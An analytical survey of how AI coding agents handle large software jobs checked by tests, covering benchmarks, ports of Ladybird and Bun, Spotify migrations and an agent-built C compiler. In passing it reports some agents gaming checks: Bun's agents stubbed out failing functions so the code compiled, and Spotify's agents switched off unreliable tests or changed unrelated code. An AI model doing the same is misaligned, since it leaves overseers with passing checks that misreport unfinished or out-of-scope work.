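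MirrorCode compares only the text that a program prints, so a mistake in a file the program saves goes undetected unless a test prints the file's contents. ProgramBench can also compare changes to files and exit codes, which report whether a program succeeded.

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow while the original program still runs. A person can run it on new inputs from real use and add the outputs as test cases, as teams that port software often do, but this won't make the rebuilt code readable.

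### Why agents did so much worse on ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, published in May 2026, and none fully solved any task. One of the nine, Opus 4.7, solved more than half of the tasks in MirrorCode, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of ProgramBench tasks.

Program size does not explain the difference. ProgramBench includes large programs such as FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter, but its median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and its smallest has 212. The agents did not get a perfect score on the small programs either. The two benchmarks differ more in other ways.

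| | MirrorCode (June 2026) | ProgramBench (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Time limit | None | 6 hours |
| Other limit | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 1,000 steps |
| Cost of Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task on average |

The visible tests probably account for much of the gap. In MirrorCode the agent can learn from them which behaviour matters and, when one fails, that its work is unfinished. In ProgramBench the agent must work out the program's behaviour by experimenting, guided by documentation that covers only part of it. The agent that wrote the hidden tests had access to the source code, so it knew far more about the program than the agent rebuilding it.

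Yang and colleagues argue that the tests are fair because an agent can run the original program on any input and see the result. Their audit found no test that used an undocumented command or option. An agent can still fail to think of the right input, though. The coding-tool company Factory, whose experiment appears below, set aside one candidate task because the score depended on an undocumented environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the surrounding system. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task remake, adds controls for fairness, duplicated tests, faulty environments and cheating. Differences in how carefully the tasks were prepared may therefore also explain part of the gap.

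The time and step limits appear to have mattered less. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so most would have stopped when they did even with longer limits. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one step. The agents had no failing tests to show them how much was missing.

No experiment has changed only the visibility of the tests, so we cannot tell how much of the gap each difference explains. Newer models soon did better under ProgramBench's conditions. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported the first full solution on 12 May, six days after the paper's date. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two levels of reasoning effort, writing the program in C at one and Python at the other.

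### Agents that stop early

Factory investigated early stopping directly. The company sells a coding agent called Droid, so its results are a vendor's findings about its own product. Luan (2026), in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, describes how Droid attempted 24 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks in two ways. In the first, a single agent wrote the program, checked it and decided when to stop. In the second, Factory divided the work among three agents that used the same model:

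- The *validator* studied the original program and wrote a large set of golden-output tests before any coding began.
- The *implementer* wrote the new program and never saw those tests.
- The *orchestrator* read the validator's findings, told the implementer which features were missing or faulty, and decided when to stop.

This arrangement gives the implementer useful feedback without showing it the validator's tests. When Droid rebuilt gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images, the orchestrator listed weak areas such as contour lines and hill shading, and the implementer then had to study for itself how the original program handled them. The validator could add tests but could not relax them to suit the new program. The validator allowed only two exceptions to exact matching, for a memory address and a date that changed from run to run.

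With Fable 5, the single agent wrote 17,000 lines for gdal and passed 36% of ProgramBench's hidden tests. It had time and budget left but judged the work complete. The three-agent system wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90%. It also raised the median score for all three models that Factory tried.

| Model | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% | 89.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 75.4% |
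| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 66.2% |

Not every program improved. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for the log viewer lnav fell from 43% to 21%. No rebuilt program passed every hidden test, although several came within 1%. The Fable 5 figures also include six programs on which Factory used Claude Opus because safety filters had blocked Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the same problem in other testing, with a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. Each fallback passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

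Factory attributes the gain to the independent tests and treats the larger budget as a consequence, because the single agents stopped on their own. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tests from that of the budget, because Factory did not try a single agent that had to keep working for as long. On gdal, the three-agent run took 197 hours, compared with 15 for the single agent, and used 14 times as much computing credit. Factory also ran each combination only once. It chose the tasks by hand and dropped some on which a single agent already did well, which would make the average gain look larger.

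The validator used little of that budget. On gdal it used about 2% of the credits, a quarter of what the single agent had used on its incomplete version. Nearly all the rest went to writing the missing parts of the program.

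## Porting and migrating software that already works

The agents in MirrorCode could not see the original code. A team that *ports* its own software, rewriting it in another language, can show an agent all of the old code. The team can also keep the old version running and look inside it, so it can compare more than the final output. A *migration* is a smaller change of the same kind, such as moving to a new version of a library.

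Three teams have published accounts of porting or migrating working software. The team behind the Ladybird web browser ported part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, from C++ to Rust. Bun's team moved its software, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Spotify uses agents to make the same change in many *repositories*, the separate stores where its teams keep their code.

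| | Ladybird | Bun | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work given to an agent | A small prompt, one of hundreds | One file, later a group of errors or a failing test | One migration in one repository |
| Main check | Both versions produce identical output | The existing test suite | Each repository's own build and tests |
| Origin of the check | Existing tests, plus a comparison added for the port | Bun's team, before the port | Repository owners wrote the tests, and a central team built the system that runs them |
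| Work left to people | Choosing the order and the style of the code | Writing the rules with an agent, correcting the process, deciding to merge | Writing the prompt and reviewing the changes |

### Small prompts and an exact comparison at Ladybird

Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, describes porting the part of Ladybird's engine that translates JavaScript into *bytecode*, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. A lexer splits the text into words and symbols, a parser arranges them in a *syntax tree* that records which operations belong together, and a generator turns the tree into bytecode. Kling, who founded Ladybird, started with this part because it was fairly self-contained and already had many tests.

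He used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, but decided himself what to port, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. He estimates it would have taken him several months by hand. If he used 300 prompts, that averages about 80 lines per prompt. After the first translation, he had different models search the code for mistakes and bad patterns.

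From the start, Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He compared their syntax trees and bytecode. He ran 52,898 tests from test262, the official test suite for the JavaScript language, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and no test did worse than before. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script, which tested them on code that nobody had chosen in advance. According to the project's newsletter, Ladybird (2026), the Rust version is now on by default on all platforms.

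The check was so strict and quick to run that Kling could probably have delegated much larger tasks. He says he used small prompts to steer the agents. One of the things he decided himself was what the Rust code should look like, which can't be checked by comparing bytecode.

### Why it helps to compare each stage

Suppose a faulty parser groups additions from right to left, reading 4 + 2 + 1 as 4 + (2 + 1). The answer is still 7, so a test of the final result passes. But JavaScript also uses the plus sign to join text. 1 + 2 + "3" should give "33", because the engine first adds 1 and 2 and then attaches the text. The faulty parser gives "123". A test of final results catches the fault only if somebody thought of mixing numbers with text. Comparing the faulty parser's syntax tree with the correct one catches it on either expression, because the trees have different shapes.

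Comparing the output of each stage also shows where the fault is. If the old and new versions agree after the lexer but disagree after the parser, both parsers received the same input, so the agent can go straight to the new parser. If it had only the final result, it would have to consider the lexer, the parser and the bytecode generator. In the earlier repair model, this kind of information made larger batches worthwhile.

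Comparing a port with the original as they run helps more when the program runs for a long time, because an early mistake affects everything after it. In *Engineer Two*, Conner describes a programmer who wanted to recreate the engine of SimTower, a game about managing a tower block. He first had language models work from the game's machine code, but they went in circles. He succeeded by running the original in an emulator and having a model compare the state of the two games byte by byte. At the first difference, the model stopped, corrected its code and restarted the comparison. Comparing only the finished towers would have shown that something had gone wrong, but not when.

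The drawback of an exact comparison is that the new version has to resemble the old one internally. Two compilers can produce different bytecode that does the same job, and the comparison rejects the new bytecode even though it is correct. Kling therefore had the Rust code copy the way the C++ code assigns *registers*, the numbered slots that hold temporary values. He admits that the result reads like translated C++ and plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the old version. If simplifying it changes the bytecode, the exact comparison will fail, and the team will have to rely on tests of what the scripts do.

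### Bun's port of half a million lines

Bun was a much larger job, with 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports that agents ported all of it in 11 days. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors Bun kept having, such as using memory that the program had already released.

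Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. The work went as follows:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns. Agents then recorded how long the program needs each stored piece of data.
2. He tried the process on three files.
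3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the 1,448 files, which averaged about 370 lines. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
5. Agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

The test suite made this possible because Bun's team had written it in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against either version. On one Linux system, its 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

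The tests could not check individual translated files, because none of the new code ran until the agents had assembled the whole program. During the translation, the only check was the reviewing agents. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that the compiler had accepted but that would free the same memory twice.

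Several things went wrong. Agents sharing a copy of the code ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and he told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems like these.

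The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about $28 per hour of human work replaced, compared with at most $3 for gotree. The $28 excludes his own time and all work done after the merge.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, an *assertion*, a line that checks something the programmer expects to be true, runs in every build of Bun. Released builds omit the Rust version of that line. One such line also added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed. Without it, automatic page updates broke in some projects in the released build, although the debugging build worked correctly.

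Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests at all in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Sumner justified the port with a long list of bugs that the same tests had failed to prevent, and Kelley asks why those tests should be good enough for a million lines that nobody reviewed. He is right that tests cannot show that two versions agree on behavior the tests don't cover, and the 19 faults are evidence of this. Sumner did read a lot of the new code beside the old, though far from all of it.

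The objection is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for them whether or not a test covers the code. But the compiler cannot check everything inside *unsafe* blocks, where the programmer is responsible for using memory correctly. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. It also found functions that the port had wrongly marked as safe. The port therefore passed all the tests while still lacking some of the protection that motivated it.

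michaellady (2026), in *Lessons learned*, identifies a check that Bun could have added. According to this analysis, which AI agents helped to produce and which therefore needs some caution, nobody recorded the Zig version's behaviour and compared it with the Rust version's. The tests contained expectations that programmers had written down, so a difference that no programmer had anticipated went unnoticed. Feeding random inputs to both versions would have revealed some of these differences. The analysis classes five of the 22 changes made in the two days after the merge as repairs of defects.

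The merge took place on 14 May, and the first stable release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 August. In those 14 weeks, the team did security reviews and tested its parsers on random inputs. By July these tests had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Two weeks after the release, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues and labelled at least five of them as faults new in 1.4.0. One made Bun save a compiled program in the wrong folder. Version 1.4 also added many features, so the port may not have caused all five.

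Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could repeat the port if they have an extremely good test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and the willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Few projects have such a test suite, and a team without one would have to write the tests before it could delegate a port of this size.

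### Spotify's many small changes

Before it had agents, Spotify automated migrations with Fleet Management, a system that ran scripts to make the same edit in thousands of repositories. The scripts handled simple edits well but grew as they had to handle exceptions, and one that updates Java libraries reached more than 20,000 lines. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes how, for harder migrations, the company replaced the scripts with an agent called Honk that follows a written prompt. Fleet Management still selects the repositories and opens a *pull request* (a proposed change that somebody can review before it becomes part of the code) in each one.

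A single prompt can start hundreds of jobs, but each is small and succeeds or fails separately, so a mistake in one repository doesn't force anyone to discard the work in the others. But if the prompt is wrong, the same mistake can appear in every repository.

The checks are programs that Spotify calls *verifiers*. They format and build the code and run its tests. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* explains that the system chooses verifiers based on the files in the repository. For example, if it finds a file used by Maven, a tool for building Java programs, it turns on the Maven verifier. The agent can request verification at any point, without knowing which verifiers will run, and gets a brief confirmation or the most relevant error messages. All the verifiers run again when the agent has finished, and the system opens a pull request only if they pass.

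Tests could pass even when an agent had done more than the prompt asked, and some agents rewrote unrelated code or switched off unreliable tests. Spotify therefore had a second model judge whether each proposed change matched the prompt. This judge rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions. The agent corrected itself in half of those, leaving about one session in eight unresolved. Spotify had not measured the judge's accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the rejected changes were bad.

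The company later removed the judge. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that the judge was blocking valid changes and that verification steps in the prompt became enough as models improved. Separate machines now build and test Honk's work, because the original Linux set-up could not build iPhone apps.

Spotify reported that its early migrations took 60 to 90% less time than writing the code by hand would have. By March 2026, teams were merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every ten days, up from 1,000 every three months half a year earlier. Review then became the bottleneck. Spotify has responded in part by letting the person who runs a migration approve its pull requests, and it is considering merging documentation changes automatically. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days.

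Each check takes little effort because Spotify had already done most of the work. Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, attributes the results to 15 years of work on internal tools and common standards. A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* supports this. It describes a migration of about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data in stages) to new versions of two datasets. The team gave up on using Honk for one of three pipeline frameworks because that framework's pipelines varied too much for a single prompt. The other two were more uniform, but their repositories rarely had tests that ran when the code was built. Honk could not check its own work there, so the pipelines' owners had to test each change by hand.

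The team completed 240 automated pull requests and estimated that this saved ten engineering weeks. It had also estimated that the entire migration would take ten weeks by hand, so the saving appears to leave out the time the owners spent testing.

### When the old version is wrong

As in MirrorCode, the old version's mistakes become part of the standard. Test262 gives Ladybird a second standard that is independent of the old code, but Kling found only that no test did worse, so a test that the C++ version failed could still fail in Rust.

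Bun's agents copied at least one old bug without anyone noticing. The Zig code that stored file names had an *off-by-one error*, which made it reach one place past the end of a list. The error was practically impossible to trigger because the limit on file names was 8.4 million. But an agent left a placeholder in the Rust code that lowered the limit to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that, which triggered the old error and crashed the program. The team had to fix both the placeholder and the old error.

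A difference in behavior can also be an improvement. One of Bun's tests checked that a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting caused an error, because the Zig version ran out of its allotted memory. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file, so it failed the test. According to michaellady's analysis, the team adjusted the depth in such tests shortly before the merge. The adjustment was reasonable, but changing a test to suit the new code would also hide a real fault, so a person has to judge each case.

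If the work is meant to change what the software does, the old version can't show what the correct output is. Bun's Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory every time it bundled a certain project. After 2,000 rounds it was using 6.7 GB, while the Rust version was using 0.6 GB. A test that compares only the output files would score both versions the same, so the team had to measure memory separately. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had a similar problem with database connections. After a pause, the Zig version still counted dead connections as live, and new requests waited forever. Any test for that fix has to specify the behaviour Prisma wanted, because the old version never produced it.

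Kling and Sumner avoided much of this difficulty by porting first and leaving improvements until later, so nearly every difference from the original during the port was a fault. Each later improvement can be a small task with its own test.

Spotify's dataset migration could not wait in this way, because changing the data was its purpose. The team first gave Honk instructions that Claude had adapted from a guide for human engineers, and Honk often chose the wrong new field to replace an old one. Results improved once the instructions listed every replacement in a table. For some fields, the right replacement depended on the pipeline's purpose, so Honk left them unchanged and added a comment linking to the guide for the pipeline's owners to decide.

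## A C compiler built against end-to-end tests

Ladybird and Bun could compare their new code with an old version of the same program. In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel to write a C compiler, a large program with no old version to compare against.

According to Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model usage. The agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust, so an average session cost about $10 and contributed about 50 lines. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests for GCC, an established open-source compiler. It can also compile the game Doom, the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the media tool FFmpeg, the emulator QEMU, and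 Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor.

Compilers suit end-to-end testing because a tester can compile a C program, run it and see whether it behaves correctly, without knowing how the compiler works. According to *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the documentation Anthropic published with the code, each test is a folder containing a C program and its expected output and exit code.

Carlini, who ran the experiment, wrote no compiler code. He specified what the compiler had to do and a few points of its design, but spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source projects, and added tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because agents working alone would otherwise solve the wrong problem. The $20,000 does not include his time or the work other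 people had put into the existing test suites over many years.

### How the agents divided the work

No agent was in charge, and the agents had no way to send each other messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code in a separate sandbox. They divided the work as follows:

1. An agent chose a problem, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. A file called `parse_if_statement.txt`, for example, claimed the part of the compiler that reads "if" statements.
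2. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control system rejected the second claim, and that agent chose something else.
3. When an agent had finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its text file.
4. A script then started a new session, and the agent chose another problem.

Carlini had delegated the whole compiler as one job, but the agents could treat each failing test as a separate task. Dividing the work this way was easy while many tests were failing for different reasons. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source project, such as SQLite or the programming language Lua. Real projects were a harder test than the suites. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large suites but could not compile any large real project.

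### Why test output had to be short and fast

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Carlini had the test program print a few lines at most and save the details in a file. The program put the word ERROR and the cause of each error on one line, so that an agent could find it with a text search. Each session started without any memory of the previous ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress for later sessions.

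Agents track time poorly, and Carlini found that they would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent gets the same sample every time, so it can detect when a change has broken something. Different agents get different samples, and if these are independent, 16 agents running 10% each cover about 81% of the tests between them.

With sampling, an agent that breaks a single test has only a 10% chance of running that test, so it may merge the change before anyone notices. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini responded with automatic tests of each change and stricter rules for accepting it. He also reports that new features and fixes frequently broke existing ones when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, and that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could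 do.

### Where the method stalled

The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To pass this test, the new compiler had to build a working kernel, which depended on thousands of files at once. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the other agents' fixes. Claiming tasks did not help because there was only one task to claim, so 16 agents made no more progress than one.

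A working kernel is good evidence that a compiler can handle a very large program, but a failing kernel gives little idea of which part of the compiler is wrong. Ten pass-or-fail tests can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases, so finding one faulty file among 1,000 takes about ten tests even with a perfect method.

Error messages can give more information, but they may be missing or point to the wrong place. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a later project in which one agent wrote a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. Of 113 faults in the system, 45 produced no error message. In one case, the assembler encoded an instruction wrongly, so the machine read twice as much data from the disk as it should. The visible result was a damaged file system, which a mistake in the operating system could equally have caused.

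Better communication between the agents might not have solved the problem either. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents that worked on the same code without a coordinator. Their tasks either had to share an interface or required incompatible changes to the same lines. A single agent given all the tasks solved most of them. Parallel agents did much worse, and giving them a communication channel recovered only a small part of the difference.

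Adding agents also has limits when there is a coordinator. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent divide the work of rebuilding ProgramBench programs. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Beyond four workers, extra agents writing code brought little improvement, partly because they split the code into more files for the lead agent to combine. Extra agents that studied the original program before coding began continued to help, because they could investigate different features separately.

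### Using GCC to divide the kernel

Carlini's solution was to have GCC compile most of the kernel. A C compiler translates each source file separately, and a program called a linker joins the results. One kernel can therefore contain some files from GCC and others from the new compiler. An agent could now work like this:

1. The test program chooses a random set of files for the new compiler, and GCC compiles the rest.
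2. The linker joins all the files, and the test program checks whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the problem is not in the chosen files.
4. If it fails, GCC recompiles some of the chosen files and the test runs again. Repeating this leaves fewer and fewer suspects.
5. The agent works out what the new compiler did wrong in the remaining files and corrects the compiler.

Because each agent starts with a different set of files, the agents can look for different bugs. Suppose the new compiler makes mistakes in 30 of 1,000 files. If it compiles all of them, the kernel may keep failing until every mistake is fixed. A random set of 50 files contains 1.5 miscompiled files on average, and about four in five sets contain at least one. Most of the 16 agents would have a problem to work on, usually in different files. They could still duplicate work, because a single bug can affect many files.

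### Finding one faulty file among 1,000

Suppose the new compiler makes a mistake in just one of 1,000 files, number 700. The agent doesn't know this, so each time it has the new compiler build half of the suspected files and GCC build all the others.

| Build | Files from the new compiler | Kernel | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–500 | Works | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 501–750 | Fails | 501–750 |
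| 3 | 501–625 | Works | 626–750 |
| 4 | 626–688 | Works | 689–750 |
| 5 | 689–719 | Fails | 689–719 |
| 6 | 689–704 | Fails | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Works | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | Fails | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Works | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Works | 700 |

The agent can find the file in ten builds, compared with an average of about 500 if it tested the files one at a time. Doubling the number of files adds one build. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the new compiler, the kernel had 2,844 C files, so the search would take 12 builds.

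Compiling that kernel with GCC took 73 minutes on the tester's machine, so 12 complete builds would take more than 14 hours. But an agent can compile each file once with each compiler, keep both results, and then link a different selection of them for each test of the kernel.

The method narrows the search from the whole kernel to one file, but the agent still has to find which part of the compiler mistranslated which line. The method also relies on GCC being right and on the fault causing a failure every time. If the kernel crashes only occasionally, the agent may wrongly rule out the faulty file.

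### When two files fail only together

After the agents had dealt with the individual files, some pairs of files still failed together, even though each file worked separately. For example, the new compiler might leave stray digits in the unused part of a register when a function returns a small number, but assume elsewhere that the unused part is empty. If file A returned such a number and file B used it, the kernel would fail only if the new compiler compiled both files, because GCC makes neither mistake.

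Simple halving can miss this. If A is in the first 500 files and B in the second, the kernel works when the new compiler builds either half, but fails when it builds both. Carlini used *delta debugging*, a technique that narrows a failure down by systematically changing which parts are present. In this example, an agent could proceed as follows:

1. Build each half separately with the new compiler. Both kernels work, so the failure needs a file from each half. This takes two builds.
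2. Keep the whole first half on the new compiler and search the second half. Since A is always present, the kernel fails whenever B is too, and nine builds find B.
3. Keep B on the new compiler and search the first half in the same way. Another nine builds find A.

That makes 20 builds, whereas 1,000 files form 499,500 possible pairs. Pairs are also harder to notice. If the new compiler builds a random tenth of the kernel's files, that tenth has a 10% chance of including a particular faulty file, but only about a 1% chance of including both files of a particular pair.

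### What the method needs

Replacing parts with trusted ones could help with other large jobs, if a trusted version of each part exists and fits the rest of the system. For example, if an online shop rebuilds its software and the end-to-end test fails, its programmers can put the old payment component back and rerun the test to see whether the new one caused the failure. Programmers building a new kind of software may not have a trusted version to use.

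Monperrus's agent similarly used established tools while replacing them. It first rewrote the operating system in the simpler form of C that its own compiler would support, and tested the rewritten code with GCC. The code therefore already worked when the new compiler took over, so a new failure probably came from the new tools. The agent also required its linker's output to match an established tool's byte for byte. Of the project's 23 failed test runs, 14 came in the phase when the agent switched to its own tools.

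The agent also had a quick test, which compiled 16 small programs in seconds. It ran the quick test 64 times and the slower test of the complete system 51 times. The quick test made problems easier to locate but could not replace the slow one. For example, the assembler mishandled an instruction for storing 64-bit numbers. None of the small programs used that instruction, but the operating system needed it to start. When the slow test revealed a fault, the agent added a quick test for that kind of fault so it would be easier to find next time.

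### What the tests did not secure

Carlini's compiler lacked some of the parts needed to build Linux on its own. An ordinary PC starts in a 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The compiler's output for that code was over 60 kilobytes, so the build used GCC for it instead. The compiler's own assembler and linker were also unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. A test that checks only whether the kernel works will pass no matter which tool supplied these parts, so someone has to decide how much outside help to allow.

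The independent test in *CCC vs GCC* ran into this problem. The new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without reporting an error, but linking them produced 40,784 errors. The tester had left GCC's assembler off for C files, which may be why the result differed from Carlini's. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the compiler can now build Linux, and PostgreSQL passes all 237 regression tests when built with the compiler's own assembler and linker.

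The tests also did little to make the compiled programs fast. Carlini says they run more slowly than programs compiled by GCC with all optimisations turned off. In *CCC vs GCC*, SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers to database operations but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for the version from unoptimised GCC. A single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the rest ran around ten times slower than in the GCC version.

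*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to a loop that repeats about a billion times, with each repetition taking up to 12 times as long as it does with GCC. That cannot be the full explanation, because it would make the query take at most 12 times as long, and the query took 158,000 times as long. GCC's version also finished in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion repetitions. The new compiler probably caused SQLite to find the same answer by a much slower method.

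Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found a smaller but still large slowdown, with performance averaging more than 70% below GCC's across eight standard benchmark programs. One of the programs crashed repeatedly on an Arm processor. The compiler also accepted code with type errors that GCC rejects. Compiling working programs cannot reveal this problem, because it doesn't test whether the compiler rejects faulty code.

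Within hours of the compiler's release, users of Fedora and Ubuntu found that it could not compile the "Hello world" example in its documentation because it looked for two standard files in the wrong places. A test suite can miss this kind of fault if it always runs on the same kind of machine.

### Did the agents fit the compiler to its tests?

Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, describes the AI-written compiler in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) as a "competent textbook implementation" and real progress for AI. But he argues that several design choices were aimed at passing tests, where a human programmer would have looked for a general solution. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

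Regehr (2026) examined how serious the problem was. His research group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to test compilers. In an early trial someone had posted online, the new compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr then ran YARPGen himself and used another tool to shrink each failing program, typically to a few lines. He gave the short programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which repaired the compiler.

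After 11 bug fixes, about 200,000 further programs from each tool revealed no more mistranslations. Regehr had thought the agents might have tailored the compiler so closely to its tests that nobody could make it work more generally. His result is evidence against that, at least for the parts of C that the two tools cover. He still calls the 11 bugs basic mistakes that he would not expect in a serious compiler.

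Shrinking the programs turned these bugs from large failures into small tasks, as GCC had done for the kernel. This went wrong once, when a shortened program contained code for which the C standard defines no correct result and Codex tried to "fix" the compiler to suit it. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

Some critics objected that the model had learned from existing compilers, although the agents had no internet access during the work. Lattner agrees that much of the design comes from the established compilers GCC and LLVM, but he dismisses the objection because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Still, the experiment is limited as evidence about other jobs, because Lattner found nothing new in the design and agents may do less well where they have fewer examples to learn from.

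Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies a similar limit. It cites the compiler as one of several examples of agents completing software jobs that would take people months or years. Agents often make poor decisions, but a good test suite lets them keep finding and fixing the resulting problems. For software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, it estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

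## Property tests and formal proofs, and who decides what they check

The compiler and the rebuilt and ported programs all came with test cases whose right answers other people had already worked out. Someone writing a new program may have no recorded outputs and no old version to run. They can still use a property test or a formal proof, which need only a rule that every correct version must satisfy. But somebody has to choose the rule, and if they choose badly, a faulty program can satisfy it too.

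### How a property test finds a fault

Suppose an agent writes a program that packs text by counting repeated letters, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b", and a second program that unpacks it. The tester first chooses a property to check. The obvious one is the *round trip*, where unpacking a packed text must return the original. Two programs that return their input unchanged would also pass this check, so the tester could add a second property requiring that texts with long runs of one letter get shorter.

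Next, the tester writes a *generator*, the code that produces the inputs. Suppose the unpacker expects every count to be a single digit, so it fails on runs of ten or more identical letters. A text of 100 random letters has about a one in 60 billion chance of containing such a run. A generator that picks a letter, repeats it between 1 and 20 times and then picks another will trigger the fault almost at once. Its inputs are *structured inputs*, meaning they follow the form of the data the program handles.

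The first text that fails may be long, and most of it will be unrelated to the fault, so property-testing libraries *shrink* it by trying smaller versions and keeping any that still fail.

| Text tried | Round trip | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 k's, 14 b's, 2 q's | Fails | Remove the other letters |
| 14 b's | Fails | Halve the run |
| 7 b's | Works | Try a longer run |
| 10 b's | Fails | Remove one letter |
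| 9 b's | Works | Report 10 b's |

An agent given ten b's as the failing input can soon guess that the unpacker mishandles two-digit counts. Regehr's shortened C programs helped Codex repair the compiler in the same way.

### Test data that hides the fault

In September 2026, Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about software testing, ran an experiment in which agents wrote software for Zstd, a widely used file compression format. Parts of a Zstd file are strings of ones and zeros that the decompressor has to read backwards. The agents often got the direction wrong, and their own tests missed the mistake because the test data read the same both ways.

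A program that reads bits in the wrong direction still passes a test on 1001, because 1001 is the same in both directions. It fails on 1000, which it reads as 0001. Only one in 256 of all 16-bit strings reads the same both ways, so a random generator would seldom produce one, while someone who makes up a neat example by hand is much more likely to.

Other neat examples cause the same problem. Zstd can split data into four streams, with a table that shows where each one starts. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so the test could not detect a program that mixed them up. Many agents also made a mistake in a formula that adds one byte, 256 times a second byte, and 32,512. They replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR, which gives the correct result when the second byte is 0 but a result that is 256 too low when it is 1.

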